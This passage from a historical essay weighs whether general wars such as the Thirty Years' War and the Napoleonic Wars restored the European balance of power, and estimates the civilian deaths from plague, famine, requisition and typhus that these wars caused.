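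Of the five cases, the Second World War involved the clearest threat, since Hitler's government did set out to dominate Europe. Britain and France declared war in 1939, when Germany invaded Poland, largely to stop German expansion. The Soviet Union and the United States did most to defeat Germany, but they entered the war against it later. The Soviet Union had made a pact with Germany and shared Poland with it, and fought Germany only after Germany attacked it in 1941. The United States had sent Britain arms, but entered the war after Japan bombed its fleet and Germany declared war on it. Schroeder adds that several smaller states joined Germany while it was winning and left when it began to lose.

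By 1945 the old European balance of power was gone, replaced by a balance between two rival superpowers, one mostly outside Europe and the other on its edge. Gilpin observes that the main winner of a hegemonic war is often a rising power from the periphery that stayed out of the original conflict, which describes the United States in both world wars fairly well.

### What "the system survived" leaves out

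Levy gives the dates when each great power entered and left the system, so we can count the great powers before and after each war.

| War | Great powers before | Great powers after | Left the list in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War | 7 | 7 | None |
| Wars against Louis XIV | 7 | 5 | Ottoman Empire, Netherlands |
| French Revolution and Napoleon | 6 | 5 | Spain |
| First World War | 8 | 7 | Austria-Hungary |
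| Second World War | 7 | 5 | Italy, Japan |

At least five powers remained after every war, so premise 2 holds up well by this measure. But the measure is generous. The five after 1945 include Germany, which then had no government and was occupied by four foreign armies. The Dutch were on the winning side in 1713 but lost their place among the powers, having spent more on the war than they could afford. The count also leaves out states that were never great powers.

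A system of states can survive the disappearance of many of its members, but that may be little help to the people living in them. The Holy Roman Empire, which had contained about three hundred territories, ended in 1806, and a confederation of about forty states took its place in 1815. Venice lost its independence to Napoleon and never recovered it. Russia, Prussia and Austria completed the partition of Poland in 1795, while most of Europe was preoccupied with France. The First World War ended both Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, and during the Second, the Soviet Union absorbed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Schroeder complained that theorists overlook the many important actors that were either less than states or something other than states. The Holy Roman Empire is a good example.

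Emeklier and Emeklier separate wars that restored an existing system (the War of the Spanish Succession and the Napoleonic Wars) from wars that produced a new one (the Thirty Years' War and the two world wars). Only the first two wars restored a balance if "restore" means returning to roughly the earlier distribution of power. All five did if it means only that no power could dictate to the others afterwards, though this did not last long after 1918.

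### Whether states balance at all

Schroeder reviewed three centuries of European politics and concluded that threatened states often stayed neutral, joined the stronger side, or tried to rise above the quarrel through law and institutions, rather than balancing against the threat. In his account, France was already hegemonic from 1799 to 1813 and faced no steady coalition.

Colin and Miriam Elman accepted that Schroeder had shown that states in the aggregate do not balance and that balances do not generally form, and they called this a real problem for Waltz. But they said that Waltz expected balancing to fail sometimes, as it did through buck-passing in the 1930s, and that hiding and joining the stronger side were also rational responses to danger. Schroeder answered that a theory that can fit every possible policy explains nothing. He had a point, because history cannot test the theory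 if hiding, joining and resisting all confirm it.

A narrower claim is more useful because evidence could refute it. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, reported that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers or against sea powers that posed comparable threats of dominance in the wider world. Their *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) found that as naval power became more concentrated, states formed fewer and smaller coalitions against the leading sea power and allied with it more often.

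This accounts for many of Schroeder's examples. States that hid from Louis XIV or made deals with him in the 1660s faced a France that was strong but not yet close to dominating them. It also means coalitions tend to form when the challenger is already very strong, so the resulting war is large. Since premise 1 is about what the war left behind, it can hold even where the winners wanted colonies. Schroeder's evidence counts more against the idea that the powers fought for the sake of the balance.

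### Europe and the rest of history

The five wars all come from one system, so they may give a false picture of how such contests end. In a 2007 article, William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues tested balance-of-power theory on eight other cases covering more than two thousand years, including the ancient Near East, the Mediterranean of the Roman Republic and China before its unification. They found no general tendency toward balance. Balances formed in some places, but in others one state conquered or intimidated the rest, sometimes despite coalitions against it. Hegemony was more likely where the leading state could govern what it conquered and where no new powers arrived from outside.

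Europe may have escaped because the second condition was missing. Russia did much to defeat Napoleon, and the United States and the Soviet Union did much to defeat Hitler. All three had entered the European system from its edges or from across an ocean. On this account, the European powers restored their balance partly by enlarging the system, which they could not do indefinitely.

Choosing the cases from modern Europe also partly determines the answer, because a list of general wars can run for five centuries only if nobody wins one outright. In China, the list of wars among the great powers stops in 221 BC, when the state of Qin defeated its last rival. Lists of general wars also omit cases in which a challenger weakens or backs down without such a war. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* is slightly better, because it starts from rivalries between a rising and a ruling power.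 It lists sixteen in five hundred years, four of which ended without war. But it records whether war broke out, not whether a balance survived.

Defenders of the theory can reply that they meant it only for systems like Europe's, where several states of similar size had armies that could reach one another. That is reasonable, but it turns a law into a description of one region over a few centuries. The argument in five premises can accommodate this limit if premise 1 is weakened to say that general war can restore a badly upset balance, and sometimes has. A few good cases are enough to establish that, but they would not show that war usually restores a balance or that a balance needs war to recover.

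### A verdict on each war

These verdicts take the motive and the result together.

- The Thirty Years' War is partial. France and, less clearly, Sweden fought to limit Habsburg power, and several powers stood at the end, but the war started over other things and it is uncertain whether the Habsburgs could have dominated Europe.
- The wars against Louis XIV are clear as to the result, at least for the last of them. The motives were mixed throughout, and Britain's change of course after 1711 is the best sign that the balance counted for something.
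- The Napoleonic Wars are clear. One power could dictate to most of the Continent in 1810 and none could in 1815, and the victors drew the map with that in mind, even if the long peace afterwards needed more than equilibrium.
- The First World War is doubtful. It prevented a German hegemony that Germany may not have set out to win, few of the belligerents fought for a balance, and the arrangement that followed failed within a generation.
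- The Second World War is partial. The threat was real and the coalition ended it, but its two strongest members joined only after they came under attack, and the balance they left was a new one between themselves.

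## People living where the armies fought: the Thirty Years' War

All seven great powers of 1618 were still great powers in 1648, but Germany, where they did much of their fighting, had lost somewhere between 15% and 40% of its people. Most of the dead were villagers and townspeople who caught plague or starved, and few were killed in battle. The armies made plague and starvation more common by the way they fed and paid themselves.

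### How many people Germany lost

The highest estimate in common use comes from the German historian Günther Franz, who gathered a very large number of local population studies. In 1940 he put the loss at about 40% in the countryside and 33% in the cities, or nearly 6 million of the perhaps 15 million people in Germany in 1618. The map *Estimated Casualties during the Thirty Years' War* (German History in Documents and Images, 2025) still uses his data.

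Franz wrote as though everyone missing had died. Outram (2001), in *The Socio-Economic Relations of Warfare and the Military Mortality Crises*, pointed out that Franz had compared the population before and after the war, so his figures also include emigrants and children who were never born. Outram thinks deaths still account for most of the loss. Germans did emigrate, and their share of the burgesses in the Dutch city of Leiden rose from about 8% to 19%, but the total number of burgesses was small.

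Births fell too. In the Hessian village of Grandenborn, baptisms in the ten years after 1636 averaged less than a quarter of their level before 1626. But the village had also shrunk from 82 households in 1618 to 15 in 1639, according to *‘If you make the people run away, you will starve’* (Pert 2024), a study of the war's refugees. Baptisms therefore probably fell more because there were fewer parents than because families were smaller.

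Critics objected that Franz's local studies mostly counted households rather than people, that villages understated their numbers to reduce their taxes, and that nobody could tell how he got from local figures to national ones. He may also have relied on the places that suffered most. Outram finds these objections weaker than they look. For household counts to show a 40% loss when the population had not fallen, the average household would have had to grow by two thirds, say from five people to more than eight. Tax collectors had good reason to challenge low returns. And when the historian Edward Eckert used parish registers, which were not tax records, he found similar losses in five German provinces between 1631 and 1636. Many English-language historians have nevertheless preferred 15% or 20%, though Outram could find no method behind either figure.

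Wilson (2010), in *The Thirty Years War*, estimated that about 1.8 million soldiers and at least 3.2 million civilians died, and that the population fell by a fifth or more. His estimates cover the whole Holy Roman Empire, which included Austria, Bohemia and northern Italy as well as Germany. Franz's loss of nearly 6 million people is fairly close to Wilson's minimum of 5 million dead, although their percentages look far apart.

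### Why the battles explain so little

Estimates of more than two million battle deaths would explain a good part of the loss, but they are probably much too high. They go back to the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, who applied the casualty rates of major battles to the full strength of every army in every year of the war. Outram objects that even the major battles involved only 30,000 to 70,000 men, while about 210,000 were under arms at the end of the war. Sorokin also counted the wounded, and perhaps only a quarter of casualties died. Levy's total of 2.07 million is about double Sorokin's figure for the German side alone, and it probably has the same flaws.

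The demographer Boris Urlanis estimated that nearly 200,000 soldiers died in battle and twice as many of disease, or 600,000 in all. Outram subtracts those who would have died anyway over thirty years, which leaves about half a million, perhaps half of them German. Those German deaths equal just over 4% of the population loss that Franz estimated. No estimate that Outram considers credible exceeds about 5%.

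Wilson's total of 1.8 million dead soldiers is three times Urlanis's. It starts from about 450,000 men killed or wounded in action, more than twice Urlanis's number for battle, and adds three deaths from disease for each of them instead of two. Deaths from disease make up most of the gap between the two totals. If Wilson is right, over a third of the 5 million dead were soldiers, and the toll of bystanders was the remaining 3.2 million civilians.

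Soldiers murdered civilians, but these killings barely affect the total death toll. Parish registers record 30 such killings at Landsberg am Lech in 1632 and 1633, 40 at Bayreuth, 13 at Monheim and 7 at Weiden.

The great exception is Magdeburg, a Protestant city that refused to surrender to a Catholic army under Count Tilly. His troops broke in on 20 May 1631 after a seven-week siege. According to the magazine History Revealed, about four fifths of the 25,000 inhabitants died, many by suffocating in the cellars where they hid, and only 200 of 1,900 buildings escaped damage. In *The Thirty Years War 1618-48*, a review of recent scholarship, Wilson calls the sack unintended. It became the most notorious event of the war, but its 20,000 deaths were less than half of one per cent of the war's 5 million.

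### What the civilians died of

To find out what killed the rest, Outram used a catalogue of deaths from sickness, hunger and military action that Gottfried Lammert published in 1890. The catalogue draws on local histories, chronicles, and town and church records. Outram sampled a quarter of the page references in its place index and noted the cause each report gave. This yielded 348 reports of mass mortality for 1618 to 1648.

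| Reported cause | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plague | 224 | 64% |
| Hunger | 43 | 12% |
| Typhus and similar fevers | 15 | 4% |
| Smallpox, measles and the like | 9 | 3% |
| Military action | 9 | 3% |
| Dysentery | 8 | 2% |
| Unknown and other | 40 | 12% |

These are shares of reports, not deaths, so a town where plague killed thousands counts the same as a village where hunger killed fifty. Where a report gave several causes, Outram usually counted hunger ahead of disease to make the changes the war brought easier to see. The 12% for hunger may therefore be a little high compared with plague.

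Lammert's interests and habits could also have distorted his catalogue. He was mainly interested in epidemics, so he may have missed deaths from other causes. He did not test his sources, and he wrote at a time when German historians tended to describe the war in the darkest terms. Outram still uses the catalogue, with caution, because it broadly agrees with other evidence.

Nobody can now tell typhus from typhoid or relapsing fever in a chronicle, but plague is easier to identify because people at the time knew its symptoms well. *Genotyping Yersinia pestis in Historical Plague* gives their diagnosis some physical support, reporting DNA of the plague bacterium from a wartime grave of three soldiers in Brandenburg. One grave is enough to confirm that plague was present, but not to establish the 64%.

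### How many would have died anyway

Plague and famine also struck Germany in peacetime. In 1611, seven years before the war, 40 places in Outram's sample reported mass deaths, almost as many as the 42 in 1634, the worst year of the war. The physician Karl Kisskalt blamed the losses of the 1630s largely on a plague that he argued would have come without the war. He cited Milan, Verona and Venice, where plague killed enormous numbers from 1629 to 1631. Guellil, Rinaldo and colleagues (2021), in *Bioarchaeological insights into the last plague of Imola (1630–1632)*, describe that epidemic as one of the deadliest ever to hit northern Italy. There was a war in the region at the time, and soldiers from Germany may have brought the disease, but no army attacked any of the three cities. Outram accepts that plague could kill on this scale without a war.

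Outram used two simulations by the demographer Alberto Palloni to estimate how the population would have changed in peace. Both assume the population grows by 0.22% a year between crises, which would add about 12% over fifty years without a crisis.

- In the harsher simulation, a crisis comes every ten years on average, lasts five years and raises the death rate by 80% to 90%. After fifty years the population has fallen by 37%.
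- In the milder one, a crisis comes about every 33 years, lasts two years and raises the death rate by 18% to 20%. After fifty years the population has risen by 3%.

Outram calls this range uncomfortably wide. He uses its midpoint, 17%, as a rough estimate of the population loss that ordinary misfortune would have caused between 1600 and 1650. Germany lost about 40% in only thirty years, so he concludes that the war must explain much of the difference.

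The comparison is fairer if both periods are the same length. If the simulated changes came at a steady rate, over thirty years the population would fall by 24% in the harsher case, fall by 11% on Outram's midpoint, or grow by 2% in the milder case. Subtracting each of these from the total loss gives the part the war caused, here for a population of 15 million.

| Change without the war | War's part if Germany lost 40% | War's part if Germany lost 20% |
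|---|---|---|
| 24% loss | 2.4 million | None |
| 11% loss | 4.4 million | 1.4 million |
| 2% gain | 6.3 million | 3.3 million |

The truth probably lies nearer the milder simulation of ordinary life, which makes the war's part in the loss larger. In the harsher simulation the whole country spends about half its time in crisis, whereas real crises usually struck some districts and spared others. That simulation also has Germany losing more than a third of its people every fifty years, but the population was roughly stagnant before the war. Someone who combined the harsher simulation with the lowest estimates of the loss could conclude that the war made no difference to Germany's population, but that combination is hard to believe. There is also no reason to treat the midpoint between the two extremes as the most likely value.

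Two other comparisons, neither based on simulation, support the same conclusion. In earlier epidemics, losing 10% to 15% of a region's people was severe, but between 1632 and 1639 losses of 40% were common. The epidemic also reached almost everywhere. Only five of some 800 parish registers that Eckert examined for these years showed no serious rise in deaths.

The timing of hunger also suggests that bad weather was not the only cause. Harvests were poor for much of the 1620s, but there were few reports of famine. Reports multiplied from 1631, four years before the great harvest failure of 1635. In 1634, according to Lammert, the harvest was sufficient in "areas spared by troops and mice".

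### How the armies spread hunger and disease

Historians have linked war to civilian deaths in three ways: hunger weakens people's resistance to disease, hunger kills them directly, and the movement of soldiers and refugees spreads infection. Outram thinks weakened resistance explains little in the Thirty Years' War. Plague killed the well fed as readily as the starving, and typhus epidemics came from crowding in cold, dirty places. Hunger does make people more vulnerable to diarrhoeal diseases, but those account for only 2% of his reports. Hardly anyone has studied whether malnutrition affects the course of plague, so his conclusion rests partly on a lack of research.

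He finds better evidence for direct starvation in the diary of William Crowne, who travelled through Germany with an English ambassador in 1636 and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. At Mainz, people fought so violently over food from the ambassador's boat that some fell into the Rhine. Crowne described them as starving, not sick, and his party took care to avoid towns with plague.

There is also good evidence that the armies spread infection. Rats and fleas don't travel far by themselves, but soldiers could carry fleas in their bedding and clothes to the houses where they slept. The epidemic of the 1630s followed roughly the same routes as the main armies, beginning in the south, reaching Brandenburg in 1636 and ending on the Baltic coast in 1639.

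But even 210,000 soldiers were less than 2% of Germany's population, and the military historian Martin van Creveld calculated that a fertile region could feed an army of 60,000 on the march with a small part of its harvest. Soldiers brought wives, children, servants and traders, who sometimes outnumbered them, but Germany should still have been able to feed them all. Outram argues that it could not because the damage depended less on how much the armies needed than on how they took it.

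The orderly method was the contribution, a payment that an army demanded from every community within reach. The commander set the sum, local officials collected it in money or goods, and the army used it to pay its soldiers. The soldiers bought food from traders or from the families who had to quarter them for weeks or months. The system was harsh, and some historians compare it to a protection racket, but villagers could share the burden and keep farming.

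Contributions worked only where an army stayed long enough to run an administration. King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden needed two years to set one up in the lands he occupied, and two years later his successors lost the battle of Nördlingen and, with it, most of southern Germany. When the money ran out, unpaid soldiers at first mostly stole what they needed. As hatred grew between soldiers and peasants, who sometimes killed stragglers, the soldiers also burned houses and crops and slaughtered animals they could not use.

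Villagers then began to flee before the soldiers arrived. Those who fled left their fields unsown, so the next harvest was smaller for everybody, including the army. Pert shows that flight also increased the burden on those who stayed, because the army set the contribution for the village as a whole. If Grandenborn's contribution had never changed, each of its 15 remaining households in 1639 would have owed more than five times as much as in 1618. The villagers did complain that they were paying as if the whole village still stood. When they couldn't pay, soldiers plundered them, and more people left.

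Most refugees went to the nearest walled town. Hans Heberle, a village shoemaker, fled to Ulm 28 times between 1631 and 1648. An official count in November 1634 found that refugees made up almost 40% of the people in Ulm. They brought plague in from the villages, and by early 1635 so many people were dying of it that the council stopped funeral sermons for the victims. Strasbourg had taken in almost 10,000 adult refugees by January 1622, and about a fifth of them died within a few months. Years later, when the city held perhaps 30,000 refugees and food was running out, it expelled them into the countryside, where there was even less to eat.

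Outram's best example of the whole sequence is Hesse-Kassel, which included Grandenborn. Tilly's soldiers arrived there in 1623 and at first lived under an agreement with its ruler about what each household had to supply. They plundered but did not kill. In 1626 they killed four civilians, the first such deaths on record there. That year Grandenborn buried 187 people, having buried no more than 25 in any year since 1598. The civil administration went bankrupt and the ruler abdicated. From then on, villagers fled at the first news of troops. By the late 1630s, soldiers were likely to kill anyone they caught in the open.

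Commanders knew this hurt them too. A French marshal of the next century warned his men that they would starve if they drove the people away. But a commander who expected to move on, or expected the enemy to take whatever he left, had little reason to spare a district. In 1635 the imperial soldier Peter Hagendorf recorded that his army harvested what it could around Colmar, then trampled and burned the rest. Such deliberate destruction was fairly rare, according to Outram, so most of the hunger was collateral harm rather than an attack on the peasants.

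Outram puts much of the blame on weak discipline. Commanders recruited mercenaries with the promise of plunder and could hardly punish them for taking it. Many soldiers were also foreigners with no ties to the people they robbed. Gustavus Adolphus issued rules to protect civilians, but by March 1631 one of his generals was admitting to "unheard of excesses".

Wilson is more sceptical of the old picture of uncontrolled mercenary armies. Recent studies of imperial and Swedish strategy show that governments still directed their armies in the last years of the war and used them to improve their position at the peace talks. Both views can be true, because a general could control where his regiments went without controlling what they did in a village. Wilson also notes that small raids and outposts did much of the damage to the population. If governments did keep control, as he argues, they bear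 more of the responsibility, because they chose to keep fighting with armies they could not afford to feed.

The English civil wars of the same period support Outram's emphasis on how soldiers treated civilians. England had armies, sieges and a bad harvest in the late 1640s, but its population grew by about 3.5% between 1639 and 1651. Outram attributes the difference partly to a shorter war and a richer country, but mainly to fewer atrocities, no mercenaries, and closer ties between soldiers and civilians. Fewer people fled, so disease spread less. In a later article, *The Demographic Impact of Early Modern Warfare* (2002), he writes that civilian deaths in the century's longer land wars "had little to do with the fighting itself".

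### The deaths after Sweden's entry

Deaths rose most steeply after Sweden landed an army in 1630, the intervention most often described as restoring the balance of power. Outram considered the war before the 1630s "just another European War". In Outram's sample, the number of places with mass deaths rose from 9 in 1631 to 23 in 1632, 30 in 1633 and 42 in 1634, and was still 36 in 1635. Earlier plagues had brought one or two years of mass deaths at a time.

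The fighting in Germany had largely stopped by 1629, but Sweden's arrival restarted it and spread it south as far as Bavaria. The intervention that helped stop the Habsburgs therefore also helped create the conditions in which most of the bystanders died. This strongly supports premise 3, that such wars kill many bystanders.

The timing does not show that the Swedes caused all these deaths, or that Germany would have been safe without them. The imperial armies lived off the land in the same way. They had reduced Pomerania to destitution by January 1629, more than a year before the Swedes landed there, and the collapse in Hesse-Kassel came earlier still. Plague returned to central Europe about every ten years, and the last epidemic had been in 1625 and 1626, so another was due in the mid-1630s. It is also unknown whether a victorious emperor would have kept the peace while taking church lands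 back from Protestants.

The last years of the war make it harder still to blame the armies alone. Sweden and France fought the emperor until 1648, with more than 200,000 men still under arms at the end, but the sample has no more than seven reports of mass deaths for any year of the 1640s. Plague had mostly disappeared from Germany by then, and the harvests were good. There were still reports of hunger, even in 1648, but the enormous losses of the 1630s came when the armies and the plague were both present.

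## Neutral and occupied peoples: the Napoleonic Wars

The Napoleonic Wars are the clearest case of a general war that restored a balance of power. They also harmed many people whose governments had stayed out or given in. Denmark was neutral when Britain bombarded Copenhagen, and Spain was France's ally when French troops occupied it. Many of the German towns where typhus broke out in 1813 belonged to small states that had submitted to Napoleon years earlier.

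### How many people died

Most estimates of military deaths from 1803 to 1815 fall between 2.5 and 3.5 million. Estimates of civilian deaths range from 750,000 to 3 million. The historian Charles Esdaile puts the total, including both soldiers and civilians, at 5 to 7 million.

Soldiers are easier to count than villagers because armies kept lists of their men, and nobody kept such lists of villagers. Jacques Houdaille sampled one in 500 of the men on the French army's rolls, estimated how many of the missing had quietly gone home, and concluded that 900,000 to 1 million French soldiers died between 1800 and 1815. A century after Waterloo, Prinzing (1916), in *Epidemics Resulting from Wars*, still complained that writers usually covered only losses within the armies. Parish registers help, but historians have to gather them one by one.

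The lowest estimate of civilian deaths, 750,000, is probably too low. Spain had about 600,000 excess deaths, and Prinzing thought that typhus killed at least 200,000 people in Germany in 1813 and 1814. Even if half the Spanish dead were soldiers, about 500,000 civilians died in these two countries. The estimate would then leave only 250,000 civilian deaths for Russia, Poland, Portugal, Italy and Austria over twelve years.

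### Copenhagen, 1807

In July 1807 Russia made peace with Napoleon at Tilsit, which left Britain almost alone against France. Denmark had one of the largest fleets in Europe and controlled the entrance to the Baltic, where the Royal Navy got much of its timber and rope. The British government feared that France would force Denmark into the war and use its ships for an invasion. Simms and Peak (2022), in *From Commerce to Violence*, find that the government acted on an accumulation of reports it could not check, rather than on any single report. Some were true, but the report that the Danes were preparing their fleet for action was false.

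Britain offered Denmark an alliance and promised to return its fleet after the war if Denmark handed it over, but the Danes refused. Denmark faced a commitment problem because it could sincerely promise to stay neutral but could not promise that France would let it. Napoleon did give the Danish envoy an ultimatum on 6 August to declare war on Britain or face war with France. But he did not ask for the fleet, and the British expedition already had its orders.

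By mid-August a British army had surrounded Copenhagen. Its commanders could not get at the Danish fleet directly, so they decided to bombard the city until the government handed over the ships. One senior officer wrote that surrender would come through "the suffering of the inhabitants themselves". Over three days from 2 September the British fired more than 6,000 shells and rockets, and the fires destroyed over a thousand buildings. The Danes then surrendered the fleet. The traditional death toll is 2,000, but Simms and Peak cite a recent estimate of about 195. Many residents had left before the siege closed. If the lower estimate is right, the traditional toll was about ten times too high, and figures for remote villages deserve even less confidence.

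The British aimed at the town to frighten its people, so these deaths were not collateral harm. Denmark also had some weight in the balance of power, since its fleet was the reason for the attack. The people under the shells were still bystanders, because Britain wanted the ships rather than them, and most had no say in what either government did.

Lord Palmerston, a future prime minister, conceded in Parliament that Britain had set aside the law of nations, but said that self-preservation, a law of nature, required it. Opposition peers answered that Britain had justified its long war against France as a defence of that same law. Richard Wellesley, who supported the attack, argued that neutral individuals were always sacrificed in war, and "so also might neutral nations".

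The attack kept the fleet out of French hands, though Napoleon might never have got it. It also drove Denmark into an alliance with France, and the two countries fought Britain until 1814.

### How requisition moves the cost of war

Copenhagen suffered from a deliberate decision. Far more people in these wars suffered because armies had to eat.

A government that feeds its own army has to buy grain, hire wagons and tax its subjects to pay for both. Wagons are slow, and the horses that pull them need fodder. An army that requisitions its supplies avoids most of this. Its officers ride ahead and order each town and village to supply bread, meat, fodder, carts and beds, sometimes for a receipt and often for nothing. The army moves faster and the government spends less, but the burden falls on the people who live along the road.

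Suppose a hundred villages hold 50,000 people and enough grain to feed them for 180 days, and an army of 100,000 arrives. If it leaves after a week, it has eaten two weeks of the villagers' food, which is painful but probably survivable. If it stays, soldiers and villagers together eat three times as much as the villagers did alone, and the grain runs out after 60 days. Horses make the shortage worse, as does a second army coming up the same road. If the soldiers also take the plough oxen, the next harvest will be smaller.

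Requisition also gives powers less reason to settle, as in the earlier bargaining example, because it lets them shift part of their losses onto the inhabitants of a third country.

The armies of the French Revolution lived off the land partly because they had grown faster than the state could supply them, and Napoleon kept the practice because it let his armies move faster. It worked fairly well in rich, densely populated regions such as northern Italy. It worked less well in Spain and western Russia, which were poorer and where the armies stayed too long or came back the same way.

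### Spain and the Madrid famine

In March 1808 King Charles IV of Spain told his subjects to stay calm because the French army crossing his kingdom belonged to his good ally Napoleon. Within weeks Napoleon had forced him off the throne, and Spain revolted.

The French army in Spain had meant to bring supplies from France, but guerrilla attacks on the convoys made it requisition from local farmers instead, according to Prados de la Escosura and Santiago-Caballero (2020) in *The Napoleonic Wars*. The British army requisitioned too. It promised to pay, but farmers had to travel to Lisbon and wait weeks for the money, so many sold their claims at a heavy discount. Both armies seized livestock, which meant less meat and milk at once and fewer animals for ploughing later. They also forced muleteers, who carried most of Spain's inland trade, to carry for them.

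Spain, a country of about 11 million, had an estimated 600,000 excess deaths from 1809 to 1813, according to a study used by Prados de la Escosura and Santiago-Caballero. They suggest a total loss of nearly one million, which they reach by adding direct casualties to the excess deaths. That sum may count some people twice, and famine had already cut the population in 1803 to 1805, so 600,000 is the safer figure. Most of the dead were civilians. In the district of Valdeorras, only one ninth of the dead were soldiers.

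Local experience varied a good deal. Albacete resisted, soldiers sacked it several times, and mortality there rose by more than half in the worst years. In Ávila, which resisted less, mortality stayed at its pre-war level except during a second French occupation in 1812 and 1813. Zaragoza resisted through two sieges and lost about 54,000 people. Prinzing attributes all of those deaths to typhus. That is hard to believe, because the French took the city street by street, but disease in the crowded cellars probably did cause most of the deaths.

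Madrid suffered a famine between the autumn of 1811 and the summer of 1812 that killed about 20,000 people, roughly a tenth of the population, by the usual estimate. The city was not under siege, but the 1811 harvest was poor and the war kept it from bringing in grain from elsewhere. The French, as occupiers, bear much of the blame, but the guerrillas fighting to expel them also seized grain, including supplies bound for Madrid in 1813. José Aparicio's 1818 painting of the famine leaves out the guerrillas' seizures and shows ragged citizens proudly refusing food from French soldiers. The Museo del Prado's *The year of the famine in Madrid* describes the painting's message as propaganda.

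### The road to Moscow

About 600,000 soldiers crossed into the Russian Empire in June 1812 and a few tens of thousands came back, according to Scientific American. Much less is known about the people along their route. Many lived in Lithuania and Belarus, which Russia had taken from Poland within the previous forty years in an earlier adjustment of the balance of power.

Napoleon had stocked large depots for the 1812 invasion of Russia, but the wagons could not keep up and his soldiers were soon foraging. The retreating Russians destroyed stores to deny them to the French, and peasants burned and abandoned villages along the route. Smolensk burned in August and Moscow in September. The French started home in October and were soon back on the same stripped road, where the remaining villagers also needed food and shelter for the winter.

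At Vilna (now Vilnius) the survivors packed into unheated hospitals and private houses. *Historic and Prehistoric Epidemics* reports that researchers found DNA from typhus or trench fever, both carried by lice, in up to a third of the soldiers in mass graves there. The townspeople caught typhus from the survivors, and Prinzing records that some 8,000 of Vilna's 30,000 Jewish inhabitants died. He blames their "avarice" in keeping dead soldiers' clothes, though poor people needed warm clothing in the freezing winter. The charge reflects prejudice, since he did not make it against the poor families of Hanau, near Frankfurt, who did the same a year later.

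No reliable total exists for civilian deaths. Some guesses equal the number of Russian soldiers who died, which the historian Adam Zamoyski puts at about 400,000, but no count supports these guesses. Prinzing assumed that typhus had struck civilians throughout the region but admitted that he had no figures.

### Typhus in the German towns

Germany is better documented because its towns recorded burials. The sick soldiers who came out of Russia scattered towards home or the nearest French garrison, and typhus appeared wherever they slept. Lice moved from their clothes and straw to the families who had to house them. Doctors knew the symptoms well, but *Farewell "Gift" of the Great Army* notes that none suspected how the disease spread. Some blamed bad air, and hospitals often put typhus patients in with the wounded.

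The disease faded in the spring of 1813 and returned during the summer and autumn fighting in Saxony. After Napoleon lost the battle of Leipzig in October, his retreating army and thousands of prisoners carried it west to the Rhine and into France. The victors spread it too. In Württemberg it appeared first along the routes of French prisoners and later wherever Russian soldiers lodged.

| Town | Civilian deaths in the epidemic | Usual number |
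|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | 3,499 in 1813 | 1,443 a year |
| Dresden | 5,194 in 1813 | 2,304 a year |
| Erfurt | 1,585 in 1813 | 554 a year |
| Hanau | 248 in about five weeks | 30 a month |

Prinzing estimated that typhus killed 200,000 to 300,000 people in Germany as a whole. Since the disease killed about one in ten of the civilians who caught it, he reckoned that at least 2 million people, a tenth of the population, had been ill. His estimate is an informed guess rather than a sum of local records. Bavaria's official lists show only 3,084 deaths, though he thought them very incomplete.

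The exceptions support the idea that quartering soldiers in homes did much to spread typhus. Mannheim had sick French soldiers led around the city, and typhus did not appear there. Frankfurt built a hospital outside its gates, which seems to have protected the city until there were too many soldiers and they moved into people's homes.

### Were the limited wars different?

Eighteenth-century governments also fought over the balance of power, sometimes with far less harm, so a war to oppose a stronger rival need not kill hundreds of thousands of people. In 1778 Prussia went to war to stop Austria from acquiring much of Bavaria. Two large armies spent a season in Bohemia without fighting a major battle, and Austria gave up most of its claim the next year. People called it the Potato War because the troops dug up potatoes. Thousands of soldiers died, mainly of disease, and local farmers lost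 crops, but the war did not ruin a country.

The usual explanation for the difference is scale and supply. Governments before 1789 relied on professional soldiers who were expensive to replace and likely to desert if sent out to forage, so governments fed them partly from magazines (stores of flour and fodder set up in advance). A commander in the 1750s rarely had many more than 80,000 men on a battlefield. About half a million men in all fought at Leipzig, and about 3 million Frenchmen served between 1792 and 1815.

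Prussia's experience in the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763 undermines the contrast between eighteenth-century and Napoleonic warfare. Austria, France and Russia fought to reduce Prussia's power, and historians commonly estimate that it lost about 400,000 of its 4.5 million people, or 9%, perhaps 180,000 of them soldiers. Spain's excess deaths from 1809 to 1813 came to between 5% and 6% of its population. Prussia also invaded Saxony without declaring war, forced the Saxon army into its own and made Saxony pay roughly a third of Prussia's war costs. Supply magazines made less difference than their reputation suggests, since van Creveld showed that armies which had them still took most of their fodder from the land around them.

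Scholars disagree about whether this was a limited war. Gilpin treats the Anglo-French wars of the period as limited, but Levy includes this one among his ten general wars. Even if it was a general war, its scale would not explain the damage, because the armies were small by Napoleonic standards and still ruined the provinces they kept returning to.

Disease could also do enormous harm in wars before Napoleon's. Plague killed more than 200,000 of East Prussia's 600,000 people between 1709 and 1711, while Sweden was at war with its neighbours but Prussia was not fighting. Troops and refugees helped to spread the plague, although a harsh winter had already weakened the province.

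The toll therefore seems to depend mostly on how long hungry, infected armies stayed among civilians. Fighting to restore the balance of power affects both how long armies stay and how large they are. Governments accept efforts they would refuse over a province when defeat could mean taking orders from a conqueror, and in 1813 Prussia introduced general conscription to fight France. But Napoleon's own ambitions account for much of the harm. He invaded Spain and Russia to extend his control, not to restore a balance, and the Russian campaign brought typhus to Germany.

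The second half of 1813 comes closest to showing how much harm the effort to restore the balance of power added. By June typhus had nearly vanished from the French army, and both sides had agreed to an armistice. Napoleon let Austria's deadline for peace terms pass, Austria joined the coalition in August, and the fighting resumed. Doctors in Württemberg had reported only 20 typhus deaths in the first half of the year, but the epidemic that followed the Battle of Leipzig killed 17 doctors there. A compromise peace in July might have spared many of the affected towns if Napoleon had kept it, though the coalition had good reason to doubt that he would.

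## Colonial subjects and distant famines: the two world wars

In the Napoleonic Wars, most of the bystanders who died were near the armies. In the two world wars, governments could also starve people their soldiers never saw, by stopping the ships that fed them, buying up their grain or sending merchant ships elsewhere. Many of the dead were colonial subjects who had no say in whether to fight.

### How many people died

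| War | Soldiers | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 9–10 million | 6–10 million | 15–20 million |
| Second World War | 15–25 million | 25–55 million | 40–80 million |

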